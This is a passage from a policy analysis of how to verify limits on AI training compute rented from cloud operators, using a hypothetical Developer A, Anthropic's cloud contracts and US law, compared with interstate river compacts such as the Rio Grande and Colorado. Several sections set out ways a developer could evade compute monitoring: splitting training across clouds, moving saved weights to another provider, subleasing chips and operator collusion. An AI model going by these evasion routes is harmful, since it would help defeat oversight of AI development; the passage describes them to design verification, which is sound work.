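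Invoices can't settle how much compute a customer used, because many of them don't depend on use. Mint's *Explained* describes a true-up clause in Amazon's contract with Anthropic that requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the $110 billion minimum by April 2036. According to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two data centers, and that fee would be the same whether the chips trained constantly or sat idle all month.

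The verifier should instead ask for the operator's allocation log, which records when a job or a customer's system took and released control of each chip. If the customer runs its own scheduler on reserved machines, the operator may see only that the customer held the machines. The verifier can then check the power meters. If the chips behind the disputed 4 million chip-hours drew only idle power, Developer A's figure of 20 million is credible. If the chips were working, the verifier should count the 4 million as unaccounted for until someone explains it.

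Cloud One may instead have lent the idle chips to someone else. The meters would then correctly show 24 million active chip-hours, 20 million of which belonged to Developer A. If Cloud One attributed all 24 million to Developer A and another 4 million to the second customer, it would count those 4 million hours twice. The verifier can detect this by adding the hours Cloud One reports for all its customers to the idle time and comparing the total with the number of chips in the building.

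The parties could choose to limit reserved capacity, since contracts are easier to inspect than logs. Heim and colleagues call an estimate based on reserved capacity a theoretical compute budget, and it sets an upper limit on what the customer could have used. But a developer that reserves one pool of chips for all its work, as Anthropic appears to do, has no separate reservation for training. Developer A's rented chips alone provide 87.6 million chip-hours a quarter, so counting all of its reserved capacity, whatever it was used for, would put it over its 60 million cap every quarter.

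With long contracts, a developer would also be most tempted to exceed a limit when business was poor. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations with its customers' freedom to leave. If demand fell, the company would have paid for chips it didn't need to serve customers, and training on them would cost it little extra.

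### What renting makes harder

Each cloud company sees only its own part of a customer's compute use. If Developer A used 35 million chip-hours for covered training at each of two clouds in one quarter, it would exceed its cap by 10 million, yet neither operator would see anything unusual. A developer could also evade a cap on single runs by training a model partly at one cloud, then moving the saved weights to another. Heim and colleagues recommend common reporting standards and propose that operators share information in a form that protects customers' privacy. With a central verifier, the operators wouldn't have to exchange anything with each other, which matters because they compete and a customer's compute use can reveal when it plans to release a model.

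Subleasing makes it harder to tell who used a chip. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes a financing company that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic, and a separate twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus belonging to TeraWulf. One company can therefore own the building, another the chips, and a third run the jobs. When a reseller is involved, the cloud's records may name only the reseller. If Developer A sublet 1,000 chips to a startup for a quarter, 2.19 million chip-hours could go unreported because each company assumed the other had reported them.

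Whether companies share a site also affects where the meters have to go. Amazon's Rainier campus is dedicated to Anthropic, so a meter at its boundary measures one customer's electricity. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II data centers, and in May it was also training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. A boundary meter there can't separate the two companies' use, so the verifier would need meters on the racks and a record of which company held each rack.

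Many customers encrypt their work. With confidential computing, which Microsoft and Amazon offer in some form, the chip processes data inside a protected area that even the operator can't read. The operator can still count the chips and hours, and can usually measure power and network traffic volume, so encryption doesn't change the metered total. It mainly prevents the operator from checking what the work was. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use.

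An agreement between two countries may be hard to verify at data centers in a third. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* reports that Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion agreement with the startup Volta for computing power from a data center in Norway. If the United States and China made a compute-use agreement, Norway would not automatically have to admit their inspectors, and its privacy law might restrict what Volta could send them. Similar conflicts have already arisen over data stored abroad. The US passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to get data that American cloud companies stored overseas, and Europe's highest court has struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the US.

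Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would then share agreed information with the US. For a compute-use agreement, it would probably be simpler to allow covered training only at sites whose host state has consented to inspection. The verifier could treat any other rented site as fully used for covered training. At a site with 10,000 chips, that would add 21.9 million chip-hours a quarter to Developer A's counted use, so the developer would have good reason to obtain the host state's consent before signing a lease.

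### Operators with a stake in the customer

Heim and colleagues warn that an operator and a developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same company or close partners. Amazon and Anthropic are an example of close partners. According to Mint, Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, may invest another $20 billion and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion, released in stages as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, and it has no voting rights or board seat. Amazon also sells its own AI models. Anthropic earned 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

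Amazon's reports could be biased in either direction. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and would gain if Anthropic trained a better model than the limit allowed, so it has a reason to report too few hours. But it also competes with Anthropic and might gain from reporting too many. The minimum payment weakens Amazon's motive to underreport to protect its sales, because it would receive its $110 billion even if a limit left some of the chips idle. It would still lose any spending above the minimum.

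SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and either company can end their compute agreement on 90 days' notice. This is a normal commercial term, but it would let a rival withdraw compute that a developer had planned to use within its allowance. The verifier should tell operators only what they need to know about their own sites, and never how much of a customer's limit remains.

When an operator and its customer are close partners, Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny, whistleblower programs and, in the longer term, rules that keep operators sufficiently independent of their customers. To oversee operators in general, they also recommend spot checks and a registry of advanced chips. For a compute-use agreement, a meter owned by the verifier matters most where the operator and customer are close, because matching records from the two companies are weak evidence when both benefit from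 the same error.

### Clauses that fix responsibility

An operator is in much the same position as the US Bureau of Reclamation on the Rio Grande, which runs the dams, but the compact binds the states. Published work on cloud oversight recommends reporting and record keeping but doesn't appear to offer contract terms for a case like Developer A's. The terms below are one way to close the gaps.

First, exactly one party should be answerable for each chip-hour. By default, this would be the company whose job occupied the chip. A company that sublets chips would remain answerable until the verifier had registered the new user. If a startup rents chips from Developer A and uses them to train a model for Developer A, the hours would still count against Developer A's limit. Whoever reserved a chip would be answerable for its idle time, but idle time would not count toward the limit.

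Each operator would then have to report directly to the verifier instead of sending its figures through Developer A. The report would state reserved, allocated and idle chip-hours separately, by chip type and by day. Developer A would submit its own log at the same time, and neither side would see the other's figures until both had committed to them. Otherwise the operator could copy Developer A's numbers to save work and please its customer.

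The verifier would match the two sets of records job by job where possible. Many differences will have ordinary explanations. An operator may count servers while the developer counts chips, so that 2.5 million hours on eight-chip servers at Cloud One equal Developer A's 20 million chip-hours. The parties also need to start and end the quarter at the same time. If one side ended it six hours later than the other, a cluster of 11,000 chips would create a difference of 66,000 chip-hours. Until the companies explain a larger difference, the verifier would use the higher figure, but only after confirming that both figures measure use, and that it isn't comparing, for example, 24 million reserved hours with 20 million used ones.

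Audit rights must extend to every company in the chain. Developer A would agree to rent only from operators that accept inspection, and the operators would have to put the same condition in their contracts with landlords, resellers and owners of leased chips. The verifier would need building access from one company, serial numbers from another and usage records from a third. If any of them refused, the chips involved would count as fully used for covered training.

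These terms are much easier to negotiate before a contract begins. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs to 2036, and Anthropic can't cancel it unless Amazon seriously breaches it. A developer in that position couldn't threaten to leave if its operator refused to admit inspectors, so where contracts already exist, a law would probably have to require operators to admit them.

### What the law requires of operators

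The US nearly required some cloud companies to report their customers' training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers, and the department proposed one in January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, a practice known as know-your-customer, and report when one of those customers trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, according to *Compute Monitoring*, a 2025 note by Lu in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*.

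President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This removed only part of the proposed rule's basis, because the rule also rested on an order from Trump's first term. The rule was still a draft when Lu wrote in late 2025. Even in force, it would have been of limited use to Developer A's verifier, because it didn't cover American customers and focused on individual training runs instead of total use.

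Biden's order had also required companies to report the location of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Developer A has 60,000 chips across all its sites, so it would have been exempt.

Proposals on remote access concern whether foreign companies may rent advanced chips at all. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls on chips to cover renting access to them, in September 2024 and again in January 2026. The first bill lapsed in the Senate, and the second will lapse too unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 instead requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent larger clusters to Chinese companies. The rule gives operators a reason to learn who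 their customers are, but a license to supply chips doesn't give a verifier a count of the hours each customer uses.

The EU's AI Act requires a model's developer, not the cloud company that rents it the chips, to estimate training compute. Separate EU rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use. Several hundred H100s would be enough to reach that threshold. The figures could help a verifier check a site's total, but they don't show which customer used the electricity.

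Lu mainly asks what the US government could lawfully demand from operators. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but under the Supreme Court's third-party doctrine it generally doesn't protect information they voluntarily give to a business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person had dialed, but distinguished them from the content of the calls. Lu compares compute purchases and usage logs to the dialed numbers, and encrypted training data to the content of the calls. The government could therefore probably obtain records of chip-hours without a warrant, but probably not the training data.

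The second half of that argument is less certain. Courts haven't decided whether encrypting data in the cloud creates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption resembles writing in a foreign language, which gets no special protection. Courts also disagree on whether customers give up their rights when they accept a cloud company's terms of service. Lu adds that an operator that searches customers' data only because the law requires it may count as a government agent, in which case the Fourth Amendment applies to its searches.

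The First Amendment matters because a duty to report is compelled speech. Courts tend to allow such duties in commerce if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. Lu thinks a duty to report when a training run took place and how much compute it used would pass. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously might not, because that judgment is an opinion. Lu thinks an order to build a way around the operator's own encryption would face the strictest review and probably fail, if courts treat encryption software as expression. Apple and the FBI argued over a similar question in 2016, but the FBI got into the iPhone in question by other means before a court could settle it.

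This favors having the operator report only chips and hours, while Developer A decides which jobs were covered training and defends its classification to the verifier. Deciding whether a research project has "minimal" effects on capabilities requires judgment, and Lu considers it risky to demand similar judgments from operators. Developer A can consent to a deeper inspection of its own code and data when it joins the agreement, which avoids much of the constitutional problem. It can't as easily consent for the people whose requests its models answer, so the verifier may have to check the 70 million serving hours without reading most of what customers wrote.

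## River agreements with an operator or a formula in dispute

Nobody has tried clauses like these on cloud providers, but states that share rivers have faced both an operator between the parties and a disputed formula. On the Rio Grande, the Bureau of Reclamation's dams stand between one state's delivery point and the other state's farms. On the Pecos, two states disagreed for decades about how to calculate what one owed the other. On the Republican River, the Supreme Court ruled in a single judgment that a state had used too much water and that the formula for measuring its use was wrong.

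### Scheduled deliveries on the Rio Grande

Colorado, New Mexico and Texas signed the Rio Grande Compact in 1938. Each upstream state's yearly obligation depends on how much water passes gauges higher up the river. The states measure water in acre-feet. One acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,233 cubic meters. New Mexico's schedule includes these values.

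| Flow at Otowi Bridge (acre-feet) | Delivery owed at Elephant Butte (acre-feet) | Share of flow |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 286,000 | 57 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 621,000 | 62 percent |
| 2,000,000 | 1,595,000 | 80 percent |

New Mexico therefore keeps a larger share in dry years. For flows between two listed values, the states interpolate, so a flow of 950,000 acre-feet at Otowi Bridge would require a delivery of 581,500 acre-feet. They measure the delivery as the flow just below Elephant Butte dam plus any net gain in the reservoir during the year.

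New Mexico's delivery gauge was originally at San Marcial, but changes in the river made its records unreliable. In 1948 the compact's commission, which has one voting member per state, unanimously replaced the gauge and the schedule. The compact allows this if the new measurements leave the states' obligations substantially the same. The commission's rules also call for a year of overlapping records, where practicable, before anyone abandons a gauge. A verifier replacing a compute meter could also keep overlapping records, though a few weeks would probably be enough.

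Any shortfall in New Mexico's deliveries against the schedule is a debit, and any surplus is a credit. The commission adds these up from year to year. The invented example below is in thousands of acre-feet.

| Year | Owed | Delivered | Result for the year | Running account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 621 | 541 | Debit of 80 | Debit of 80 |
| 2 | 406 | 366 | Debit of 40 | Debit of 120 |
| 3 | 800 | 870 | Credit of 70 | Debit of 50 |

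New Mexico's accumulated debit may not exceed 200,000 acre-feet, and Colorado's may not exceed 100,000, with exceptions for water held in newer reservoirs. A credit of more than 150,000 acre-feet in one year counts as 150,000. A state in debit must keep an equal amount of water in its own newer reservoirs, as far as they have room. In January, Texas can demand the release of that water if the main reservoirs are low, which gives it some security for the debt.

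The account has no averaging window and runs until Elephant Butte Reservoir spills. A spill cancels all debits, because Texas can't store a repayment when the reservoir is already full, and reduces any credits. Debits also lapse when the reservoir would have spilled under a standard rate of release. Kelly (2025), in *Agreements Governing Colorado’s Rivers*, counts six spills since the dam was completed, most recently in 1995.

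### Pumping below the gauge

The US Bureau of Reclamation releases water from Elephant Butte, about 105 miles north of Texas, to an irrigation district in each state and sends up to 60,000 acre-feet a year to Mexico under a 1906 treaty. Its contracts cover 88,000 acres of farmland in New Mexico and 67,000 in Texas, a split of about 57 to 43 percent. But the compact never specified how much water the states were dividing in those proportions.

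Its drafters left this out because they could not accurately measure the flow at the Texas border, which canals and ditches crossed in so many places, according to Smith (2026) in *Fourth Interim Report of the Special Master*. Federal control of the dams also made it hard to hold New Mexico to a fixed delivery there. Smith is the federal judge the Supreme Court appointed to oversee the later lawsuit between the states.

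When drought began around 1950, farmers in southern New Mexico started pumping much more groundwater. Some irrigation water normally drains off the fields or seeps through the soil back to the river, where farmers downstream can use it again. Wells intercept this return flow and also draw water from the river. New Mexico could therefore deliver everything it owed at Elephant Butte while wells farther south removed some of that water. Reclamation then had to release more water for the same amount to reach Texas.

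Reclamation responded with an equation that predicts how much water a given release will make available to the two districts. It fitted the equation to records from 1951 to 1978 and has used it since about 1980 to decide how much each district may order. Heavy pumping had already begun by 1951, so the equation's baseline includes the pumping of those years.

Few people objected while water was plentiful, but in 2003 and 2004 Texas users didn't get their full share. In 2008 Reclamation and the two districts agreed to reduce how much water the New Mexico district could order. New Mexico sued in 2011, arguing that the agreement made it bear losses that Texas and the federal government had partly caused. Texas brought its own case in 2013 over New Mexico's pumping, and the federal government joined that case with much the same complaint.

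### Two settlements, one rejected

In 2022, the three states agreed on a settlement that would have treated pumping at 1951 to 1978 levels as complying with the compact and required Reclamation to transfer water between the two districts. The federal government objected, arguing that pumping at those levels violated the compact. In *Texas v. New Mexico and Colorado* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the settlement 5–4 because it would have ended the federal government's claims without its consent. The Court didn't decide whether the pumping was illegal.

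After further mediation, the states filed a revised settlement, which the Court approved on May 26, 2026, according to Western States Water (2026). The National Agricultural Law Center (2026) describes it as largely similar to the rejected settlement. The main change is that the new decree places no duties on the federal government. Reclamation, New Mexico and the two districts instead signed separate agreements on how to run the dams and pay for transfers.

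The decree adds a measurement point below the pumping, at a gauge in El Paso. The amount owed to Texas each year depends on how much water Reclamation released from Caballo Dam, just downstream of Elephant Butte:

amount owed = 0.485886 × this year's release + 0.113382 × last year's release − 51,065

All amounts are in acre-feet, and the last number combines three constants from the decree. A release above 790,000 counts as 790,000, and a small annual adjustment allows for changes in evaporation. With releases of 790,000 two years in a row, New Mexico would owe about 422,000. With releases of 400,000 in both years, it would owe about 189,000. If a release of 400,000 followed one of 790,000, it would owe about 233,000. The formula includes the previous year's release because that release helped predict the flow from 1951 to 1978, presumably since wet ground returns more water to the river.

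The states then calculate what Texas received:

amount delivered = flow at El Paso + Texas use above the gauge − Mexico's share − flow that Texas can't use

Part of Texas lies upstream of the gauge, so water used there counts as delivered. Texas supplies most of the data on this use. It reports how many acres it irrigates, and the formula assumes that each uses 2.8 acre-feet a year. If Texas left out 1,000 acres, New Mexico would lose credit for 2,800 acre-feet. Texas meters one large well field but estimates pumping from many smaller wells, currently at 2,611 acre-feet a year. Any state that finds a significant error can ask the commission for a technical review, which may lead to corrections for past years.

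The decree sets several thresholds for accumulated shortfalls.

| New Mexico's accumulated shortfall | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 80,000 acre-feet at the end of a year | New Mexico has six years to bring it below 16,000 |
| More than 150,000, or 120,000 from the sixth full year | New Mexico is in violation |
| Above that limit for three years in a row | New Mexico owes an extra 12,000 for each of those years |

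If New Mexico falls 50,000 short every year, it must start reducing its shortfall after the second year, and it exceeds the first limit only after the fourth. A shortfall of more than 112,500 in a single year counts as 112,500, so if New Mexico fell 130,000 short, it would never owe the last 17,500. From the sixth year, this cap falls to 90,000. In years when Reclamation releases less than 200,000, the states record no shortfall or surplus. If accumulated over-deliveries exceed 50,000, Texas's district must give back everything above 16,000 within three years.

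The decree doesn't limit pumping directly, and New Mexico can choose how to keep enough water flowing to El Paso. Cuts in pumping belong to a separate agreement that, according to Smith, nobody asked the Court to approve, although Western States Water describes them as part of the decree. The law firm O'Melveny reports that New Mexico must reduce its groundwater use by about 5.9 billion gallons a year, or roughly 18,000 acre-feet, within ten years. The state plans to do this partly by retiring water rights on irrigated farmland, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

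The formula has done well in simulations but hasn't yet been used for a full year of accounting. The states modeled 78 years of mixed wet and dry weather and found that a normal release of 790,000 acre-feet would give both districts a full supply. The first full calendar year under the decree will be 2027.

### A formula that failed on the Pecos

The Pecos River flows from New Mexico into Texas. Under a compact signed in 1948, New Mexico must not let human activity reduce the flow at the border below what Texas would have received under the "1947 condition", meaning with the farms, wells and reservoirs of 1947 and a few agreed additions. The obligation depends on how much water is available each year, and the states have to calculate it because the river is no longer in that condition.

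Engineers prepared a manual for predicting the flow at the border from the flow upstream. Within a few years, much less water was reaching Texas than the manual predicted, although neither the weather nor human use had obviously changed. The manual was wrong, but the states couldn't agree on a replacement. Each had one vote on the commission and the federal member had none, so either state could block a correction.

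Texas sued New Mexico in 1974. In 1983 the Supreme Court refused to give the commission a tie-breaking vote, because the states had not put one in their compact. Smith quotes the decision's rule that a court may not order anything inconsistent with a compact's express terms. The Court could still decide for itself whether New Mexico had complied. In *Texas v. New Mexico* (1987), it accepted a finding that New Mexico had delivered 340,100 acre-feet too little from 1950 to 1983. The shortfall averaged only about 10,000 acre-feet a year, but it had accumulated over 34 years without an agreed calculation. New Mexico eventually paid Texas $14 million to settle it.

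In 1988 the Court appointed a River Master, an independent engineer who calculates New Mexico's obligation each year using a manual approved by the Court. The calculation compares the water entering the river with the water reaching Texas, both averaged over three years. The River Master sends both states a preliminary report, considers their objections and issues a final figure, which the Court will overturn only if it is clearly wrong. New Mexico may build up credits for later years but must promptly make up any net shortfall.

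The River Master has narrowed disputes but not ended them. After a tropical storm in 2014, New Mexico held back floodwater at Texas's request because Texas had no room to store it, and some of the water evaporated before Texas could take it. The River Master credited New Mexico for the loss. Texas objected, and the Court upheld the River Master in December 2020. The dispute took six years but concerned one unusual event, and both states kept receiving yearly figures in the meantime.

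### An overrun and a wrong formula on the Republican

Colorado, Kansas and Nebraska share the Republican River under a 1943 compact. It divides the water the basin would have without human use, allotting 49 percent to Nebraska, 40 percent to Kansas and 11 percent to Colorado. The states estimate this supply by adding the water people have used to the remaining flow.

Kansas sued Nebraska in 1998 over groundwater use. As Kelly explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that pumping counts under the compact to the extent that it reduces stream flow in the basin. A 2002 settlement banned new wells upstream of Guide Rock, Nebraska, and provided for a shared computer model of the groundwater. The states run the model once with a state's wells on and once with them off, and count the difference in stream flow as that state's use. They need a model because a well can take years to affect a stream,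 so no gauge can show which well caused a loss.

The settlement normally compares use with allocations over five years, but in dry years Nebraska has to meet a two-year test. Suppose Nebraska's use was 30,000, 20,000 and 20,000 acre-feet below its allocation in three wet years, then 35,000 and 30,000 above it in two dry ones. Nebraska would be 5,000 acre-feet under its allocation over the five years, but 65,000 over it for the last two. The shorter window protects Kansas because water that Nebraska left in the river three years ago doesn't help Kansas farmers in a drought.

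Nebraska failed the two-year test for 2005 and 2006. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the Supreme Court found that Nebraska had exceeded its share by 70,869 acre-feet, or about 17 percent. The Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for Kansas's losses and another $1.8 million because it had knowingly risked a breach. Water was worth more to farmers in Nebraska than in Kansas, so paying only for Kansas's losses could have left Nebraska better off for breaking the agreement.

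In the same judgment, the Court corrected the formula in Nebraska's favor. Some water from the Platte River, which the compact doesn't cover, seeps into the Republican basin from canals and irrigated fields in Nebraska. The states had agreed in a 2002 settlement that using this imported water shouldn't count against Nebraska, but the model sometimes counted it. Kansas objected that Nebraska had accepted the accounting procedures as written. The Court changed the procedures because they conflicted with the compact and with the settlement's stated purpose.

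The 2026 decree on the Rio Grande prevails over its technical appendix if the two conflict. The three states can change the appendix by unanimous agreement, and otherwise the Court can change it.

Colorado also had trouble complying with the Republican River compact. Kelly reports that in 2018 the state agreed to pay Nebraska $4 million to settle claims of overuse before 2014. A local water district built a "Compact Compliance Pipeline", which pumps groundwater into the river near the Nebraska border. This improves Colorado's position in the accounts but draws more water from the ground. A developer could likewise find ways to improve a measured total without slowing its work on AI.

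### What carries over to rented compute

The Rio Grande litigation shows the risk of drafting duties for an operator that hasn't agreed to them. The 2024 ruling concerned a government's legal claims, so it wouldn't apply directly to a cloud company, but a cloud company isn't bound by a contract it hasn't signed either. The revised settlement put the operator's duties in separate agreements that the operator signed. Developer A's limit and its cloud contracts could likewise be separate, provided that neither takes effect without the other.

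A compute-use agreement could also appoint an official like the River Master. This official would convert each quarter's meter readings into H100-equivalents using an agreed manual, hear objections and issue a total by a fixed date. If Developer A and Cloud One disagreed about 4 million chip-hours, they would have an official figure while the argument continued. The official should be able to correct an arithmetic error without either side's consent, since each state's power to veto a better formula caused the deadlock on the Pecos. Changes to what counts as covered training should still require the parties' agreement.

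Some river rules depend on being able to store water. A state in debit can hold water in a reservoir as security, but Developer A can't store unused chip-hours. A water debt also stops mattering once a reservoir spills. Compute has no equivalent event, so an account that reset only after a spill would never reset. However, compute meters respond to use immediately, so the verifier doesn't need a model to estimate the delayed effects of use in earlier years.

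The most important difference is that water follows a continuous physical path. Water released from Caballo Dam either reaches El Paso or leaves the river somewhere in between. If farmers pump more than they report, the flow at El Paso falls and New Mexico, the upstream state, appears to have delivered too little, even if nobody finds the wells.

Hidden use of compute has the opposite effect on the reading. Developer A could copy a model's saved weights and data to another provider and resume training there within hours. If it moved work occupying 10,000 chips for a week, Cloud One's meters would correctly show idle chips but miss 1.68 million chip-hours of training. Developer A would appear to be further below its limit, and no meter downstream would reveal the difference.

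Chips are a better equivalent of river water than workloads are, because they take much longer to move. The verifier could count every active hour on Developer A's listed chips as covered training unless the company proves that hour was exempt. Developer A's 8 million unaccounted chip-hours from the fifth quarter would then count against it, much as hidden pumping counts against New Mexico. The method fails if Developer A rents chips that aren't on the verifier's list, so the agreement would have to require the company to register every provider before using it and let the verifier check the company's payments for unregistered ones.

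## River agreements that count water over several years

The Republican River states judge water use over five years, or two in a drought, but the periods in other river agreements range from ten days to ten years. The Colorado River Compact adds up flow over ten years, and the 1944 water treaty between the United States and Mexico adds it up over five. The Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh divides the river afresh every ten days. All three have run into trouble since 2025, so they show how an averaging window works when water is short or relations are bad.

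### Ten years at Lee Ferry

The 1922 Colorado River Compact divides the river's basin in two. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming lie mostly in the upper basin, and Arizona, California and Nevada mostly in the lower basin. Each basin may use 7.5 million acre-feet a year. Under Article III(d), the upper states "will not cause the flow of the river at Lee Ferry to be depleted" below 75 million acre-feet in any ten consecutive years. The ten-year window rolls forward every October 1, when the year just ended enters the total and the oldest year drops out.

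The compact defines Lee Ferry as a point in the river one mile below the mouth of the Paria, a small tributary in northern Arizona. Johnson and Pereira explain in *Setting the Table* that no gauge stands at that point. The US Geological Survey measures the Colorado just upstream, at a gauge it set up in 1921, and the Paria at another that dates from 1923. Both gauges take a reading every fifteen minutes, and the flow at Lee Ferry is the sum of the two.

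Seepage and groundwater add about 123,000 acre-feet a year to the river between Glen Canyon Dam and the gauge a few miles downriver, and the Paria adds another 16,000. Counting the Bureau of Reclamation's releases from the dam would be simpler, but it would leave out about 1.4 million acre-feet over ten years. That could decide whether the upper states had complied if the total was close to the limit.

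Wetter years can offset dry ones in the ten-year total. If 8.5 million acre-feet pass Lee Ferry in each of nine years, the total is 76.5 million, and the upper states would comply even if no water passed in the tenth. Lake Powell, the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam, also helps in dry years, because Reclamation can release stored water when little flows in. From 2016 to 2025, yearly releases stayed between 7 and 9 million acre-feet.

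That storage also hid how far demand had outgrown the river. Kuhn, Tara and Fleck (2025) report in *Unfinished Business* that the water in Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the next big reservoir downstream, fell from 47.6 million acre-feet in October 1999 to 12.8 million in September 2022. Lake Mead is below the gauge, so part of that decline reflects use in the lower states. The ten-year flow at Lee Ferry stayed well above 75 million acre-feet throughout, partly because the upper states were drawing down their reserve, so the total was a poor guide to whether they could keep it above that level.

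Releases and side flows for the ten years to September 2025 totaled roughly 84 million acre-feet. In October 2026, a year with a release of 9 million dropped out of the ten-year count. Reclamation had planned to release 7.48 million in the year replacing it, with the option of cutting this to 6 million, so the new total should be between 81 and 83 million. These totals are estimates rather than gauge readings, but they agree with the forecasts. KUNC's *If Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court, 'everybody loses,' experts say* (2026) reports that officials in both basins expected the total to fall below 82.5 million by October.

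The figure of 82.5 million acre-feet includes water for Mexico. The 1944 treaty entitles Mexico to 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, and the lower states believe the upper states owe half of it. That would add as much as 7.5 million acre-feet to the ten-year obligation. Mexico has accepted some reductions, so Kuhn and Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, put the full obligation at 81.5 to 82.5 million. Water experts call this range a "tripwire" because Arizona could sue if the flow drops below it.

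The upper states dispute that they owe so much. One counterargument is that the lower states should first send Mexico any water they use beyond the 8.5 million acre-feet a year the compact allows them. Even if both sides agree on the gauge readings, a total of 82 million could therefore be 7 million above the required amount or half a million below it, depending on how the compact is interpreted.

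The margin could soon shrink further. New federal rules let Reclamation release as little as 5 million acre-feet in a bad year. Two years at 6 million, in place of two at 9 million, would lower the ten-year total to between 75 and 77 million by the fall of 2028. Two years at 5 million could lower it below 75 million, the number written in the compact itself.

### A duty to deliver or a duty not to deplete

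The lower states read Article III(d) as a duty to deliver water, which the upper states breach if less than 75 million acre-feet passes Lee Ferry in ten years. The upper states point to the words "cause" and "depleted" and argue that they are in breach only if their own diversions caused the shortfall, not if climate change did.

The upper states have a reasonable argument from the wording, because other compacts, including the one on the Rio Grande, use the word "deliver". They can also argue that a fixed delivery is unfair in a drying basin. The compact has no rule for sharing a shortage, so if they must always deliver the same amount, they bear nearly all of the loss when the river shrinks.

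The history mostly supports the lower states' position. In the 1940s officials from the upper states called the flow at Lee Ferry a duty and an obligation, and they persuaded Congress to pay for reservoirs that would help them meet it. When the upper states divided their share in 1948, according to Kuhn and colleagues, their negotiators assumed the states could use only what was left after 75 million acre-feet had gone downstream.

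Johnson and Pereira call the choice between the two readings "purely academic" and conclude that any total under 75 million is a violation. Johnson's law firm and Pereira's consultancy both work for the Central Arizona Water Conservation District, which depends on these deliveries. Kuhn's account of 1948 carries more weight on this point because he spent 22 years running a water district in Colorado, which would lose from the stricter reading. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

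A more accurate gauge would not help the Court decide. Suppose, hypothetically, that users upstream consume 40 million acre-feet over ten years and that a drier climate cuts the river's natural flow from 150 million to 113 million. Ignoring reservoirs, the flow at Lee Ferry falls from 110 million to 73 million, and the gauges correctly measure it as 2 million short of the required 75 million. The flow would have been 113 million with the drier climate alone and 110 million with the upstream use alone, so the shortfall required both. The gauge records can't show how to divide the blame between them.

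A court that adopted the upper states' reading would also have to determine how much water those states used. The compact divides "beneficial consumptive use" without defining it, and the two basins still measure it in different ways. A test based on depletion would therefore require accounting for each diversion separately, which a single measurement point was supposed to make unnecessary.

Developer A's agreement avoids this dispute by limiting recorded chip-hours, whatever caused them. If it forbade Developer A to "cause" more than 160 million chip-hours of training, the company could blame an overrun on a cloud provider's faulty scheduler, and even perfect meters wouldn't settle whether it was right.

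### Shares of water that was never there

The negotiators of 1922 had about sixteen years of flow estimates, from 1906 to 1921, and those years were unusually wet. Flow averaged around 18 million acre-feet a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. The compact and the treaty with Mexico together promise 17.5 million acre-feet a year. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that the river system now produces 13.0 to 13.5 million.

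The natural flow at Lee Ferry (what would pass without dams or diversions) has averaged about 12.4 million acre-feet a year since 2000. It has dropped to 10.3 million in the last seven years, 32 percent below the twentieth-century average, according to the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026). The table shows what each level leaves for the upper states, in millions of acre-feet a year, if they add nothing to storage and take nothing out.

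| Natural flow at Lee Ferry | Left if they owe 7.5 | Left if they owe 8.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.1 (twentieth-century average) | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| 12.4 (average since 2000) | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 10.3 (last seven years) | 2.8 | 2.1 |

At the lower obligation, a 32 percent drop in the river's flow cuts the water left for the upper states by 63 percent. No averaging window would have prevented this, because averaging only smooths variation around a level and can't correct a level that was too high from the start.

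Dividing the river by percentages would have avoided promising more water than it has. The upper states did this among themselves in 1948, giving 51.75 percent to Colorado, 23 percent to Utah, 14 percent to Wyoming and 11.25 percent to New Mexico. But states must agree on a total before a percentage gives them an amount of water. The upper states' total depends on what they owe at Lee Ferry, so the amount each state gets is now as uncertain as that obligation.

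### Federal rules in place of an agreement

The compact has no end date, but the rules for operating the two big reservoirs, last set in 2007, expire at the end of 2026. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) reports that the seven states missed a federal deadline in February for agreeing on a replacement. The lower states had offered to cut their use, while the upper states refused mandatory cuts, arguing that poor snowfall had already reduced their supply.

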